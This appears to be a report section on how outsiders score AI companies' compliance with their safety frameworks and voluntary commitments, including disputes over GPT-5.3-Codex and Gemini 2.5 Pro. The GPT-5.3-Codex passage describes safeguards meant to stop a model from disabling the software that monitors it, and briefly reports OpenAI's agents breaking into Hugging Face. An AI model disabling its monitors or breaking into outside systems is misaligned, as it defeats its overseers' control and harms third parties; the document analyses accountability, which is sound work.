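Outsiders would see even less than this. If they can check only five of B's ten promises, and find three kept and two broken, they should report that B kept between three and eight. A score of 30% would count every unchecked promise as broken, and 60% would assume that the unchecked promises were kept at the same rate as the checked ones.

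The second company could also delete the four promises it broke and report next year that it had kept six out of six.

### Scores for the text

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

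A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest for risk governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

For risk analysis, by contrast, companies have no good model in the industry to copy. Even the composite scored only 39%, and no company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

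The composite shows that each practice exists somewhere, which is strong evidence against a company's claim that one of them is impossible. It doesn't show that a single company could carry out all of them at once. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present in the documents, and they acknowledge that the documents may not reflect what companies do. The 18% figure is therefore not the share of its promises that a typical company keeps. A careful company with a thin document would score lower than a careless one with a thorough document.

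*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorts the framework's provisions by whether they require, request, allow or encourage a practice. It concludes that the framework guarantees no mitigation, largely because the chief executive can decide to deploy a dangerous model. This is a fair warning about what outsiders can insist on, but it does not predict how OpenAI will act, since the company paused work on Astra in August 2026 under the same text.

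### Scores for conduct

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, on subjects such as outside testing, the security of model weights and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies scored 53% on average.

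| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 37–43% | Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical advice on safety. Joining may have raised their scores, but they are also among the largest developers and have more staff for documentation.

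Scores varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them, but several got full marks only because they make no models that generate either, so their commitment has not yet been tested. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

Companies averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The 17% figure fits their scores for individual companies, since three companies met two of the three indicators and the other two that scored above zero can have met only one each.

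On the information-sharing commitment, all sixteen companies had joined a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. All sixteen also reported what their models could do, but such reports are hard to distinguish from advertising. Companies therefore did best on some of the indicators that required the least. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether they changed anything because of a commitment. An assessor would need that evidence to judge depth.

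Two of the researchers separately scored every indicator, judging whether each company had shown that it kept its promises. They agreed on 363 of the 480 results, or about 76%, and the whole team then settled the rest. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains, setting their own weights. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential.

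Anthropic got a B-minus for its safety framework, OpenAI got a C-plus, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-minus. xAI got a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-minus, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. Anthropic's overall grade was a C-plus, and no other company's was higher than a C.

Some of these grades are odd if they are meant to measure strictness. xAI has a published framework and got a better grade for it than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none, but it came below both overall. The institute explains that Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

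The overall grade also did not reflect an important change. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and the institute urged Anthropic to restore its own. But Anthropic got a C-plus, the same grade as in the previous edition, which predated the rewrite of its policy. Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. Others cover watermarks, military work and whether the company answered the institute's survey, so higher scores on those can offset a company's weaker safety commitments.

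The index is still useful for spotting a broad retreat across several companies, which a study of one framework can't reveal. To check whether one company kept a particular promise, a reader needs the evidence in the appendices rather than the grades.

### What public documents cannot show

Wang and colleagues gave a company no credit if they couldn't find evidence that it had met an indicator. This was a reasonable rule for a study of transparency, but it gives a broken commitment the same score as one that outsiders couldn't check. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. A company may also have good reasons for saying little about how it protects its weights, since the details would help a thief. The eleven zeros show that outsiders had no public basis for trusting those companies' security, which may still have been good.

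An assessor who works from company documents can also give too much credit, because they have to take the company's word for a lot. A description of a programme to catch malicious insiders earns the same mark whether or not the programme works. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the companies' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions and attributes much of the problem to companies judging themselves by their own definitions of safety.

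Scoring from documents can also penalise candour. When Anthropic published its list of four lapses under its own policy, it gave critics evidence that a less open company would have withheld. An assessor who only counts admitted breaches will rank the less open company higher. A better approach is to record how each breach came to light and to credit the company on visibility if it disclosed the breach itself, while still counting the breach.

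The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and there are no standardised audits. Until that changes, much of the evidence about compliance will come from disputes over individual releases.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. For that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from working against its developers, for instance by disabling the software that monitors it.

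The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. If that was right, OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it had to have the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in testing (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

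OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

The framework mentions long-range autonomy beside this duty, but only in the column that describes the risk, not in the column that lists what OpenAI must do. OpenAI can argue that the risk explains the duty, so the duty lapses when the risk is absent. But another part of the framework already responds to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model. If the cyber duty also depended on autonomy, it would add little. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, and Nathan Calvin, who had read the same documents, also thought the text was clear.

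Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was thin. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The results in its system card were mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

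OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, it might well have had to put the safeguards in place.

The two sides disagree much less about what OpenAI did. It monitored internal use of the model, but not in real time, and accepted that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment. The dispute therefore arose mainly from wording, though a gap in the evidence also contributed.

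California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard.

An assessor should probably record this as a breach of the clause as an ordinary reader would have understood it in February, and note OpenAI's interpretation alongside it. The company's clarification can cover later releases, but if it also covered this one, any company could interpret an unclear rule in its own favour on the day the rule first applied.

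### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety test results. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google published a safety report on 16 April that didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them.

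Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments it had signed at the Seoul summit. The campaign group PauseAI, which published the letter, relies on two clauses. Under Paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under Paragraph VIII, they explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all".

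PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of Paragraph I. Google said it had tested the model before release, and outsiders had no way to check. The words "as appropriate" also let the company decide whether to use outside evaluations. An assessor would have to mark this promise "could not check".

The complaint under Paragraph VIII is stronger. Fortune (2025) asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google didn't answer in its statement. The question was obvious because Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

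Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the British institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. This reply gave much of the missing explanation, five months after the release. The institute reportedly got access only after the model was public. Paragraph VIII doesn't forbid that, but a full explanation would have included it.

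Paragraph VIII has no deadline, so Google can deny a breach by saying that it explained itself in the end. Google's critics can say that an explanation is of little use once the public has been using the model for months. Who published what, and when, is not in serious doubt, so the dispute is mainly about conduct.

The promise also asked for very little. Google could have met it with a sentence or two on the day of release, and an unexplained failure to do something so easy is more worrying than an honest miss on a hard research goal. Google's score of 77% in the White House study gives no hint of this, because the evidence for that study ended less than three months before the release. A tighter clause would have made the episode simple to judge:

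> On the day we first make a model available to the public, including as an experiment, we will publish the names of any outside organisations that tested it and say whether they did so before release.
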